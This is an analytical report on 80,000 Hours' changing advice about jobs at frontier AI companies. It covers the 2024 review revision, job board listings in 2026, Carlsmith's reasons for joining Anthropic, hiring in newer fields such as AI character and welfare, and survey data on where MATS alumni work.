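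### The 2024 revision

In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the review because events since the first version had made it more concerned about frontier companies. It published the new version in August, keeping the same overall recommendation but changing much of the reasoning behind it.

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with high potential to reduce risk | "Many" | "Some" |
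| Jobs to avoid unless the reader feels "awesome" about the company | Making training of very large models more efficient; marketing, commercialisation and fundraising | The vast majority, including research on stronger models, product, design, HR, sales and operations |
| Changing the company from inside | One of the three main advantages | A bonus, but probably not a big reason to join |
| High pay | Not among the main points | An advantage, but also a reason people stay too long |
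| OpenAI | One of three companies that seem "reasonably inclined towards safety" | Specific concerns about its leadership, structure and support for safety staff |

The most important change concerned jobs that do not target safety. In 2023 a reader could assume that a junior capabilities job was probably harmless and worth taking for what one could learn. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2024 that nearly all jobs at frontier companies speed up progress towards dangerous systems, sometimes indirectly through product promotion or fundraising, and that this may be their main effect. It recommended jobs in technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, the design of company policies for releasing models safely, and information security. It considered some of these among the highest-impact jobs anywhere, partly because insiders can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders.

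These jobs can also speed up AI, and 80,000 Hours and Karnofsky both cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says there is a lot of controversy over which research does.

It also argued against the claim that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. A job offer is some evidence that the person will do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. If the person declines, the company may therefore get less done even if it hires someone else, which affects the net-effect calculation in the previous section. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in the decision.

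The revised review covers life after joining a company in more detail. Pay that rises with length of service can keep people in a job they think they should leave. Owning company shares can make governments and independent evaluators doubt the independence of someone who later applies to work for them. 80,000 Hours had also heard of companies suggesting, during the hiring process, that applicants for safety jobs try for other roles.

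Career capital remained a major argument, and 80,000 Hours still thought that for many people a frontier company offers some of the best preparation for work in AI safety. But it now listed more places to get it, including the British and American government institutes for AI, research nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, think tanks and university groups. It had also become suspicious of the argument that a slightly harmful job is worth taking for what it teaches. It quoted the expert who had cited the 6,000 conference authors, and it said that the reasoning had some merit but that people could use it to justify unethical actions.

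### Which company jobs the board lists in late 2026

On 11 November 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 openings at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. The research nonprofit FAR AI had 17. 80,000 Hours labels the three frontier companies' entries "AI safety, policy & security roles only". On its pages for Anthropic and OpenAI, it adds that safety and security jobs are the only ones it is confident in recommending, so it lists their policy jobs without the same backing. Barnes's 2024 rule applied only to OpenAI, but the board's stated policy is now to post no capabilities jobs at any frontier company.

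The accompanying warnings have become much harsher. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the job board's page on the company, stated in March 2026 that it does "not recommend almost any roles" there because of OpenAI's safety record. The job board kept listing safety and security roles because OpenAI might create AGI within a decade, in which case that work could be extremely important.

By 24 November the warning on the Anthropic page had grown stronger and covered frontier companies in general. 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* accuses them of rushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and so "gambling with our future". It advises readers to take even a safety job only if they have a confident case for its effect on safety compared with their other options, and have discussed that case with others.

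The long review does not reflect this change in tone. In September 2026 it still described the leading companies as of summer 2024 and ranked certain company jobs among the best in the world. The two texts can be reconciled, since a job can be valuable in a company that is doing harm, but the review alone gives a much milder impression than the board.

Harsher warnings have not reduced the number of Anthropic jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board. Ellen counted 33 in July 2024, and there were 38 in late November 2026. The two counts are only roughly comparable, because the listing rules may have changed and Anthropic may simply have had more safety jobs to fill. Still, 80,000 Hours now tells people that a company is endangering the world and lists dozens of jobs there on the same page. These are consistent only if recommending a job is different from endorsing the employer, a distinction Barnes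 had drawn earlier, and critics doubted in 2024 that casual readers noticed it.

### AI above other causes

Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours changed which problems it asks people to work on. In 2025 it made AI its strategic focus, though until July 2026 its job board covered a broader range of problems than its other programmes, such as one-to-one advising.

That month 80,000 Hours stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board. The board's manager explained in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that AI had progressed faster than expected during the year. The manager no longer expected progress to level off, and thought transformative AI, meaning AI that drastically changes the world, was quite plausible within five years and quite likely by 2040. The manager also thought it was unlikely to go well by default, and concluded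 that experienced people would usually do more good working on AI.

The change did not affect jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism or macrostrategy, which 80,000 Hours sees as connected to AI or worth keeping for other reasons. It accepted that non-AI work is more tractable, but thought the difference too small to outweigh the urgency of work on AI. It also responded to the objection that some people are better suited to other causes, arguing that personal fit usually depends on the type of job, since every field needs people in operations or communications. That argument works well for people whose skills transfer between fields, such as finance managers, but badly for people with specialist knowledge of one cause, such as malaria.

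To judge whether the change would drive people away, the manager looked at which jobs users clicked. Since the 2025 change of focus, about 88 per cent had clicked only or mostly AI-relevant jobs, 8 per cent only or mostly other jobs, and 4 per cent a balance of the two. These figures show that most of the remaining audience already wanted AI work. They don't measure interest in companies, because jobs at ministries and universities also count as AI-relevant. Clicks also depend on which jobs the board shows.

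Junior jobs in the three areas stayed on the board, and the manager expected to add slightly more, because these jobs build career capital. Charities close to effective altruism teach habits such as estimating probabilities carefully, and the manager hopes people who learn them will later work on AI. In 2023, 80,000 Hours had used career capital to justify non-safety jobs at AI companies. By 2026 it was using the same argument for a first job at an animal charity, while its board left out the company's engineering and product jobs.

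80,000 Hours links to three other job boards that people who disagree with the forecast can use. Barnes has told jobseekers that the 80,000 Hours board suits people who expect transformative AI in the coming years, and that others will find more variety elsewhere.

### More problems within AI

Career advisers can focus more on AI, widen the range of AI problems they cover, or do both. An adviser that dropped every cause except alignment would be doing only the first, while one that added AI welfare and kept recommending malaria charities would be doing only the second. 80,000 Hours has done some of both. Writing for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) argued in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that advanced AI is transformative enough that it could cause several of the world's largest problems. In August 2026, the career paths 80,000 Hours listed included AI security, AI hardware,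 macrostrategy, AI safety advocacy, and grantmaking for AI safety.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also discussed a wider range of concerns in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He described dangerous concentrations of power and loss of control over AI as top risks, and AI welfare as an undervalued concern. He described jobs at frontier companies as having both advantages and drawbacks.

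Todd's rewritten career guide, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, appeared in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* summarises its advice on timing as weighing the urgency of the risks against one's own career stage. A senior official can do far more this year than a new graduate can. By that reasoning, the graduate has more to gain from spending a few years building skills, unless those are the only years left in which to act. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for taking a company job to build career capital, because they leave less time to use what the job teaches.

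80,000 Hours turned against most non-safety jobs at frontier AI companies in August 2024, mainly, it said, because they speed up progress towards dangerous AI. Its advice did not become warmer after it made AI its focus and MacAskill published his longer list of problems. After both changes, 80,000 Hours put its harshest warnings yet on its job board. The board's label for company jobs still names only safety, policy and security, although the longer list also includes AI character and AI welfare.

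This counts against the idea that broad agendas have made this adviser recommend frontier AI companies more freely, but it doesn't settle whether the advice leads more people to work at them. When a job board removes jobs in other causes, company jobs make up a larger share of its listings even if it adds none. That effect was probably small in July 2026, since the manager reported no dramatic fall in the number of non-AI jobs. The earlier change to AI-focused advising may have had a larger effect, but the published advice doesn't show where the people who took it now work.

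### Using leverage from inside

In another page from 2026, *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells people who already work at a frontier company, or expect to soon, that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". The page gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the influential forecast *AI 2027*.

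Two of the three examples are people who used their experience after leaving. The page gives staff reasons to speak up or leave, but someone deciding whether to join could also read it as evidence that working at a frontier AI company for a few years is worthwhile. However, the examples are selected successes, and the page doesn't report how many employees tried to use their influence and failed.

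### The case for refusing every company job

Some critics want advisers to rule out these jobs completely. In a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one author described being asked by several promising software engineers whether to work at a frontier company, and always telling them no. The author argued that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on course to make such AI safe. The author worried that most safety work at a company either improves its products or gives it an excuse to keep building more powerful models, but did not expect companies to force safety researchers into capabilities work.

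The essay examined the usual reasons for joining. Insiders might warn the public, but companies share secrets mainly with senior staff, a known whistleblower seldom gets a second chance, and there may never be a single piece of evidence that convinces outsiders. Insiders might also change a company's course, but only if they reach a powerful position without adopting the company's outlook, push against its financial interests, and withstand the backlash. Many safety-focused people at OpenAI had already tried this and left.

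The reply to the career-capital argument was that frontier companies set such a high bar for machine learning researchers that anyone they hire is probably already good enough to do valuable research elsewhere. This is a strong point against joining to learn research, but it is less relevant to someone in security or policy, who may need to see how a frontier company works. The essay suggested technical governance and policy work at places such as RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or safety research at nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research.

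80,000 Hours agrees with the essay that most company jobs speed up dangerous progress and that companies change how their staff think. But, like Carlsmith, it holds that someone can do good in a particular job even if the company as a whole does harm, and its clearest example is security work. The essay mostly discusses researchers and never explains why protecting a model from thieves would be harmful. Part of its argument also applies to nonprofit researchers who publish, because a company can use published safety research to improve its products whoever wrote it. Working outside the companies does let those researchers choose topics without considering a company's financial interests.

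One reader responded to the essay by quoting the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz against company jobs, but noted that the remark concerned capabilities work, not alignment. Mowshowitz has criticised 80,000 Hours for accepting the idea that people might help build dangerous AI to gain career capital or a good influence over the company. But he considers it reasonable to take a safety job at a company after checking that the work is real and will not advance capabilities. The board has since adopted his position on capabilities jobs, although the review still allows an exception for readers who trust a company enough to want it to succeed.

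## Are the jobs in the newer fields inside or outside AI companies?

Adding more problems to the AI agenda can draw people to frontier AI companies only if those companies have jobs in the added fields. In 2026, this varies a lot by field. Most of the work on AI character that can change a leading model happens inside the companies. AI welfare has a few jobs at the companies and a larger number of small employers outside them. Work on concentrated power, persuasion and post-AGI governance (how to run institutions once AI can do nearly all intellectual work) seems to be mostly in nonprofits, universities and governments, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have started hiring for parts of it.

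These judgements rest on named people and advertised posts, because nobody appears to have published a count of staff in any of the five fields. The closest thing to a count is a list of philosophers on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026). The list and the comments below it name about fifteen people with philosophical training at Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when designing ChatGPT's rules, which is plausible only if he meant people it consulted.

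The philosopher Luciano Floridi has called departures from philosophy departments a "haemorrhaging". Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) called this obvious nonsense because there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs, and said actual figures would be welcome.

### AI character

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how it wants its model to behave. The document lists Amanda Askell, Anthropic's head of personality alignment, and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, with Holden Karnofsky and several Claude models among the other contributors. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in the podcast *Scaling Laws*, discuss how the company uses the 20,000-word text during training. OpenAI has a similar document, called a model spec. Neither company has said how many people work on these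 texts.

In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, Carlsmith said that a constitution can serve as instructions to a model but matters more as a tool for creating and grading training data. A company can reword a passage, train on the new version and see how the model's behavior changes. Outsiders can do the same with models whose weights are public, but they can't retrain Claude or ChatGPT.

The main outside employer is Forethought, where MacAskill works. In *AI character is a big deal*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) write that working out what characters AI systems should have and getting companies to build them that way are among the most valuable things anyone can do today. A researcher can do the first anywhere, but the second requires either a job at an AI company or influence over people who work at one.

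Some philosophers also work for the companies part-time. Samuel Elgin wrote in a comment on the Daily Nous list that he does light consulting for AI firms. He gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument, and reports on how well it reasoned. He does not help program the model.

### Why Carlsmith took the job

Carlsmith's account of his move to Anthropic is the most detailed public case for taking a company job in one of the newer fields. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019 and later led its team investigating how soon advanced AI might arrive, how fast it would develop, how much it would change the world and how dangerous it would be. He left at the end of October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November. He thought the job might be his best way to help the transition to advanced AI go well, and he considered this plausible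 enough to test.

His concession that most misalignment risk may come from models that disobey their specification has two versions. In one, it is easy to write a rule against taking over the world, and the hard part is building a model that obeys any rule at all. In the other, writing a safe specification is also hard, but developers are on course to fail at obedience first, so that is where effort should go. Carlsmith gives some weight to both and finds the first more persuasive. He still thought the specification worth working on, for six reasons:

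- A model could cause a catastrophe while obeying its specification, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for.
- A lot of behaviour may fall between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience, and this grey area may affect the risk of takeover.
- The content of a specification probably interacts with efforts to make models obey it.
- Specifications, and policies such as publishing them, matter for other long-term risks, including misuse by people seeking power.
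- Such documents may turn out to matter in ways he does not yet foresee.
- He is especially well placed to contribute.

Only the fourth reason depends on a broad agenda. The first three are about misalignment, and the last two would fit almost any agenda, so someone who cared only about alignment could have made nearly the same case for this job.

The fifth reason is also the easiest to overuse. A commenter, calebp, wrote that AI personality work could well turn out to be very important, but that this argument "rules in a bunch of random, currently unexplored projects". Carlsmith also thought he might do other work at Anthropic, such as threat modelling, model welfare or automating alignment research, if the specification turned out to be a poor fit.

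### The objections he considered

Carlsmith then answers a series of objections to people concerned about safety working at AI companies, and at Anthropic in particular.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to do the useful things that frontier companies are well placed to do, such as sharing alignment research on the strongest models, demonstrating alarming model behaviour and supporting regulation. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing good at a crippling commercial cost. This weakens his own case, since some of the most valuable actions he has in mind, such as pressing for a pause, could be very expensive. He thinks Anthropic may at some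 point need to drop out of the race, but his post doesn't say under what conditions, which Michael Dickens asked about in a comment.

**One argument is that people who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies.** Carlsmith replies that companies can support restraint, and that many proposals for slowing down are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. The second point is a good reason to do safety research, but it doesn't settle where to do it.

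**Anthropic already has too much of the field's talent.** He lists the risks as groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company, unhealthy status effects and reliance on a single organisation. He thinks these are reasons to compare Anthropic carefully with nonprofits, governments and other companies. In his own case, he judged that specification work would go notably better at Anthropic and accepted the remaining downsides. But every strong candidate can reason the same way, and their small individual contributions together produce the concentration.

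**Employees cannot speak freely about their work.** Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith settled terms for his public writing. Anthropic must approve anything specifically about his work there, including the constitution. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated on his plans. He still expected some friction from social pressure, confidential information and lack of time, and said he would treat losing the ability to write as a strong reason to leave. The terms are generous, and in March 2026 he published a long essay under them, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. But he needs approval to write about his own work, where his inside knowledge would be most useful to the public.

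One objection is that the company will change his views. He had already published many of his core views about AI, and he planned to keep in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. He would not promise that his opinions would never move closer to his colleagues', because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. He also meant to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value.

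**Joining looks like an endorsement.** He wrote the post partly to prevent that impression. He puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He writes that in a wiser and better-coordinated world, none of the companies trying to build it would be allowed to.

One reader, Greg Colbourn, found it incredible that Carlsmith's post reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic but reaches the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith's position is consistent if the companies would carry on without him and his work improves the outcome. The decision then depends on how this job compares with his next best option. He says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chooses not to explain his thinking on it.

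That may be reasonable for a private decision. Calebp pointed out that outsiders know little about factors such as team fit and motivation. Calebp felt good about this move, but thought that many people who could join Anthropic could do something more ambitious. But it makes the post a poor template, because a reader with weaker skills for the task, or better options elsewhere, could copy every argument in it and reach the wrong answer.

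### AI welfare

AI companies have very few jobs in AI welfare. Anthropic's first full-time hire in the field, Kyle Fish, joined in September 2024, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. Anthropic announced a research programme in *Exploring model welfare* in April 2025, and Fish is now its model welfare lead. The philosopher David Chalmers commented on the Daily Nous list that Geoff Keeling works on AI welfare at Google.

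Google DeepMind also appointed the Cambridge academic Henry Shevlin from May 2026. His job title is "Philosopher", and Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* lists his subjects as machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI. Shevlin (2026) still lists him as an associate director of a Cambridge research centre.

Jobs outside AI companies are more varied. *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026) describes work at the nonprofits Eleos AI Research, Rethink Priorities, PRISM and the Sentience Institute, and at New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. Few of these organisations publish staff numbers. Another employer in the field, the Global Priorities Institute, closed in 2025. Eleos AI Research's *Research Scientist* vacancy advertises a salary between $201,634 and $428,982, depending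 on seniority. The top of that range is less than half of MacAskill's figure for a technical safety researcher's pay at a company, but it is high for a nonprofit, and money probably wouldn't deter most philosophers.

People move both into and out of AI companies. Fish co-founded Eleos before going to Anthropic, according to MATS's *Kyle Fish*, while Eleos has hired from OpenAI. The outside work depends partly on the companies. Eleos carried out a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 with Anthropic's help, and MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*, a page for fellows who want to work with Eleos's chief scientist, lists possible projects that build on the group's later evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. An outside group can study public models without permission, but it needs the company's agreement to get early access to a new one.

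### Concentration of power

Few jobs at AI companies are mainly about preventing power grabs, but the subject comes up in other jobs. Anthropic's constitution directs Claude to take care to avoid problematic concentrations of power, including by Anthropic, and Carlsmith described this instruction at Yale as a way for the company to bind its own hands.

He also acknowledged that the constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline production models and does not necessarily cover others, such as research models. This gap matters a great deal because anyone inside a company who wanted to misuse AI to gain power would probably prefer a model without the constitution's restrictions. Closing it would take someone with influence inside the company, or a law.

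Outside the companies, Forethought is again a leading employer. Tom Davidson began researching AI-enabled coups while at Open Philanthropy and continued after moving to Forethought in early 2025. Legislatures, courts and campaign groups also work on concentrated power, but mostly under older names such as competition law or civil liberties, so it is hard to say which of their jobs belong to the field. People who work on this inside an AI company are in an awkward position, because their employer is one of the organisations they would need to restrain.

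### Persuasion and public reasoning

Inside AI companies, work on persuasion overlaps with work on AI character. Anthropic's constitution includes very strong honesty norms, under which Claude should avoid even white lies, and a section on manipulation. People who work on that text can affect what Claude tells an enormous number of users, even though nobody would call their job "public reasoning". Anthropic also has a Societal Impacts team that studies how people use AI, and Shevlin's work at DeepMind on human-AI relationships is related.

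Forethought has worked on the more hopeful side of the problem. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Forethought* lists articles from April 2026 on AI for epistemics (tools that help people find out what is true) and on designs for AI that helps people coordinate. Some of this work is at a very early stage. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) describes a couple of days' work and calls its conclusions very tentative. There are no published figures for staff or vacancies in this field. Much of the work, such as building fact-checking tools or running public consultations, doesn't require training a frontier model, so new employers could appear outside AI companies fairly easily.

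### Post-AGI governance

Company hiring is more visible here. Before it appointed Shevlin, DeepMind advertised a research job that covered a good part of MacAskill's list. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* quotes the advert, which called for projects on how AGI would affect economics, law, health, education and machine consciousness.

Anthropic went further in 2026 by setting up the Anthropic Institute under its co-founder Jack Clark. It combines three existing research teams, which test the limits of the models, study their use and track their effects on jobs and the economy. It also made three founding hires:

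- Matt Botvinick, a resident fellow at Yale Law School and formerly a senior research director at DeepMind, leads work on AI and the rule of law.
- Anton Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia, studies how AI could change the nature of economic activity.
- Zoë Hitzig, previously at OpenAI, connects the economics research to the training of models.

The institute was also looking for a small analytical staff, but Anthropic gave no total. The institute's advantage over a university is access to information that only the builders of frontier models have, but its disadvantage is that Anthropic owns both the information and the institute.

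Anthropic announced an expansion of its public policy team at the same time, along with its first office in Washington. Some of the team's subjects, such as model safety and transparency, fit a broad AI-transition agenda well. Others, such as infrastructure investment and protecting households from higher electricity bills, are closer to the policy work of any large company that needs power stations and political goodwill. Someone who joins the team to work on democracy may therefore spend much of the year on energy policy instead.

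Some of this work happens outside AI companies. Forethought published a series in January 2026 on what an international project to build AGI should look like, and the think tank RAND employs philosophers to work on AI governance and security. In its annual report for 2025, the research organisation GovAI set out plans to expand its presence in Washington and adapt its training to careers beyond research and policy. Governments are presumably the largest potential employer, since only they can make laws and treaties, but nobody has counted their post-AGI jobs separately from ordinary technology policy jobs.

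### What the companies mostly hire for

None of these jobs at AI companies is typical of their hiring. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared the roles open at leading companies in early March 2026 with those open a year earlier. Sales and related jobs had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

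| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Technical jobs helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

The second row shows the fastest-growing group within the first row. These employees work with business customers to find uses for AI and build it into the customers' systems.

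Denain and Hutcheson found 21 openings in OpenAI's chip project and put these at 3 per cent of the company's total, which implies about 700 openings. By their percentages, about 200 of those were in sales and about 50 in research of all kinds. The 28 OpenAI jobs in safety, policy and security that 80,000 Hours listed in November 2026 would be 4 per cent of that total, though the number of openings may have changed since March.

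Job advertisements are an unreliable guide to staff numbers. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a team with many openings may be either large or new. A smaller share for research does not mean fewer research jobs if the total has grown. They do not report separate figures for character, welfare or policy work, so their data cannot show whether those fields are growing. Their data do show that broad agendas explain little of the companies' growth as employers, since hardly anyone takes a job such as account manager because of a list of neglected problems.

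A rougher estimate suggests the same for safety work as a whole. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred.

### What employers look for

Even where jobs exist in the newer fields, someone inspired by the list may not be able to get one. Between October and December 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies for MATS Research. He presents the results as impressions, not as a quantitative study. Most of the interviews concerned technical safety, fewer concerned governance, and the results do not cover AI character or welfare separately.

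The main finding was a shortage of senior people. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so even organisations with money cannot take on many of the talented newcomers who apply. They choose people who need little supervision. Because a bad hire takes up so much of a supervisor's time, they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from someone they trust. Several organisations wanted to watch candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship allows, while others preferred four-week trials so they could see more people.

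Frontier companies distinguish between doing safety research and putting it into a product. Engineers who put it into a product have to, for example, make a model refuse dangerous requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. The interviewees thought that nobody can learn this outside a frontier company, and the companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. This suggests that work on AI character is divided between a few people who write the specification and a larger number of experienced engineers who train models to follow it. A philosopher from outside could hope for a job writing the specification, but probably not one training the models.

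Employers hiring for governance jobs most wanted direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how policy gets made, and could not learn this from reading alone. That favours people who start in a legislature or a ministry over people who go straight to a company.

Employers also expected AI to take over more of the routine research work within two to five years, leaving people to judge which questions are worth asking. Most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would place more value on researchers who can start entirely new lines of work. This would suit the newer fields, which have few established programmes to join, but it would not help new graduates, who seldom have that kind of judgement yet.

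In the newer fields, AI companies seem to be hiring people who are already established. The best-known recruits, Carlsmith, Korinek, Botvinick and Shevlin, all had long public records before they joined, so an employer could judge their work without a trial.

### Money for work outside the companies

Of the five fields, AI welfare has the clearest source of outside money. In 2025 the Digital Sentience Consortium, a group of three funders coordinated by Longview Philanthropy, issued what Caviola and colleagues describe as the first large-scale funding call specifically for AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. The consortium funded research fellowships, career changes into full-time work on the subject, and applied projects in areas such as law and public communication. The call has since closed, but one of the three funders, Macroscopic Ventures, expects to expand its grants considerably,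 and the foundation Good Ventures also appeared open to supporting the field again.

Career-transition grants matter most for where people go, because they let someone leave an old job without first finding an employer. Anthropic offers a competing route through its own fellows programme, in which it planned to include some projects on model welfare.

The other four fields have general AI funders, including the Open Philanthropy team that said it received too few applications, but no comparable call for proposals. More money may come from the companies' own staff. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them about to become very rich, were looking for philanthropic opportunities. If they fund nonprofits in these fields, more people will be able to work outside the companies. But organisations that study concentrated power would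 then depend on donors whose wealth comes from the companies they study.

### Which fields pull people in

AI character gives people the strongest reasons to join an AI company. People outside the companies can develop ideas about how a model should behave, but only the companies can train those ideas into the leading models, and few outside organisations offer jobs in the field. AI welfare could lead people either way. It has more outside employers, dedicated grants and good pay at Eleos, while the companies offer access to unreleased models and the chance to change how they treat their models.

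Jobs working on concentration of power are likely to be mostly outside AI companies, in research organisations, legislatures and regulators, because the companies are part of the problem. The same is true of the parts of post-AGI governance that need laws or treaties. Economists have more reason to join a company, because its data on how people use AI may be worth more to them than independence. In persuasion and public reasoning, there could be many jobs building tools outside the companies, but there are few employers yet. For now, someone who wants to affect what AI systems tell people may be able to do so most directly on a company's character team.

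Some academics who make these moves keep ties to their universities. Korinek joined Anthropic on leave from his university, and Shevlin kept his post at Cambridge. Harvey Lederman, a philosopher who announced in July 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and character, said he would continue to teach. A university loses less when an academic splits the week this way than when they leave entirely, but the arrangement also brings a company's interests into a place where students might look for independent advice about that company.

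## Where do people trained in AI safety end up?

Most people who complete an AI safety training programme go on to work on safety, and few report working on capabilities. It is much less clear how many work at frontier AI companies, because the programmes usually put a safety researcher at Anthropic in the same category as one at a university.

### The 2024 MATS survey

The best-documented figures come from MATS, whose fellows spend about ten weeks doing research with a mentor. In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46 per cent) responded. Of those 72, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control (ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned). Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4 per cent) was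 working on capabilities. The rest were doing other things, such as academic research on unrelated topics.

MATS first reported the capabilities figure as 7 per cent, or five people. It then found that two of the five had not completed a programme in the period the survey covered. Two more had answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including these two late answers would make the share 3 out of 74, or 4.1 per cent, but MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also answered late.

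MATS published the three alumni's descriptions of their own jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which runs the first long stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Another did both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic. The third worked at a startup incubator, supporting startups meant to improve AI safety, and few people would call that capabilities work. With so few people, how one person interprets the question can change the result by a third or more.

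A bigger problem is that the alignment category includes safety jobs at AI companies. MATS told a reader that alumni in those jobs had generally chosen it, though some had also ticked capabilities. So an unknown share of the 49 per cent worked at frontier companies. MATS said it was separately finding out where every alumnus worked and would publish the results.

One respondent was about to join an Anthropic team that builds "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a flaw that researchers can study. None of the reasons given for joining requires a broad agenda. The respondent hoped to do useful alignment work and inform the company's safety policies, and also mentioned experience, career capital and savings.

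### What the missing answers could hide

If the 72 respondents were 46 per cent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not answer. If a share q of those 85 worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni, including the one known case, is (1 + 85q) / 157.

| Share of non-respondents working on capabilities | Share of all alumni working on capabilities |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
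| 1.4%, the same as respondents | 1.4% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 27.7% |
| 100% | 54.8% |

If we assume nothing about the people who did not answer the survey, the share working on capabilities could be anywhere from 0.6 per cent to about 55 per cent. The top of that range is implausible because it requires all 85 non-respondents to be working on capabilities, when only one of the 72 respondents was. About a fifth of the respondents were doing neither alignment nor capabilities work, and presumably many of the non-respondents were also studying, between jobs or working in an unrelated field.

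The bottom of the range is also doubtful, because someone who has left safety for capabilities has less reason to answer a survey from a safety programme and may prefer not to. Two of the three known cases answered late, which is consistent with capabilities workers being slower to reply. Counting all three raises the minimum to 1.9 per cent.

A census of all alumni would remove this guesswork. MATS says the information is usually public, so a census would not have to depend on who replies. If it recorded each person's employer, team and starting date, it could distinguish company safety staff from other alumni and show who changed teams later. It would not show why people took their jobs, or what they would have done without the training.

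### Later figures from MATS

When it opened applications for its ninth programme in 2025, MATS stated that 80 per cent of the alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent had co-founded safety or security startups that were still active. It also stated that more than 200 alumni worked at a group of leading employers. This group includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also employers such as the AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research and METR, so the total does not measure how many worked at the three frontier AI companies.

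MATS had trained more than 500 people by 2026, when it repeated both percentages for the same group of pre-2025 alumni. The figures are much more recent than the survey, but neither announcement breaks them down by employer or explains how MATS decided what counts as safety work.

In a forum discussion about whether training programmes feed capabilities work, a commenter from MATS wrote that the programme's long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. If this ratio and the 80 per cent figure describe the same people, about 10 per cent of alumni work on capabilities, roughly seven times the share in the 2024 survey. Some of the increase could be people the survey missed. If the share was already 10 per cent in 2024, about 17 per cent of non-respondents must have worked on capabilities. Alumni may also have changed jobs since then, and the companies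 have hired many more people.

### Nine fellowships checked by hand

Another dataset avoids the problem of unanswered surveys because a researcher compiled it from the public profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes. The largest were MATS (218 people), GovAI (118), ERA (84) and Pivotal (67), and the other five were Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS. The nine programmes cover technical research, governance and, in Tarbell's case, journalism, so the dataset is much broader than the MATS survey.

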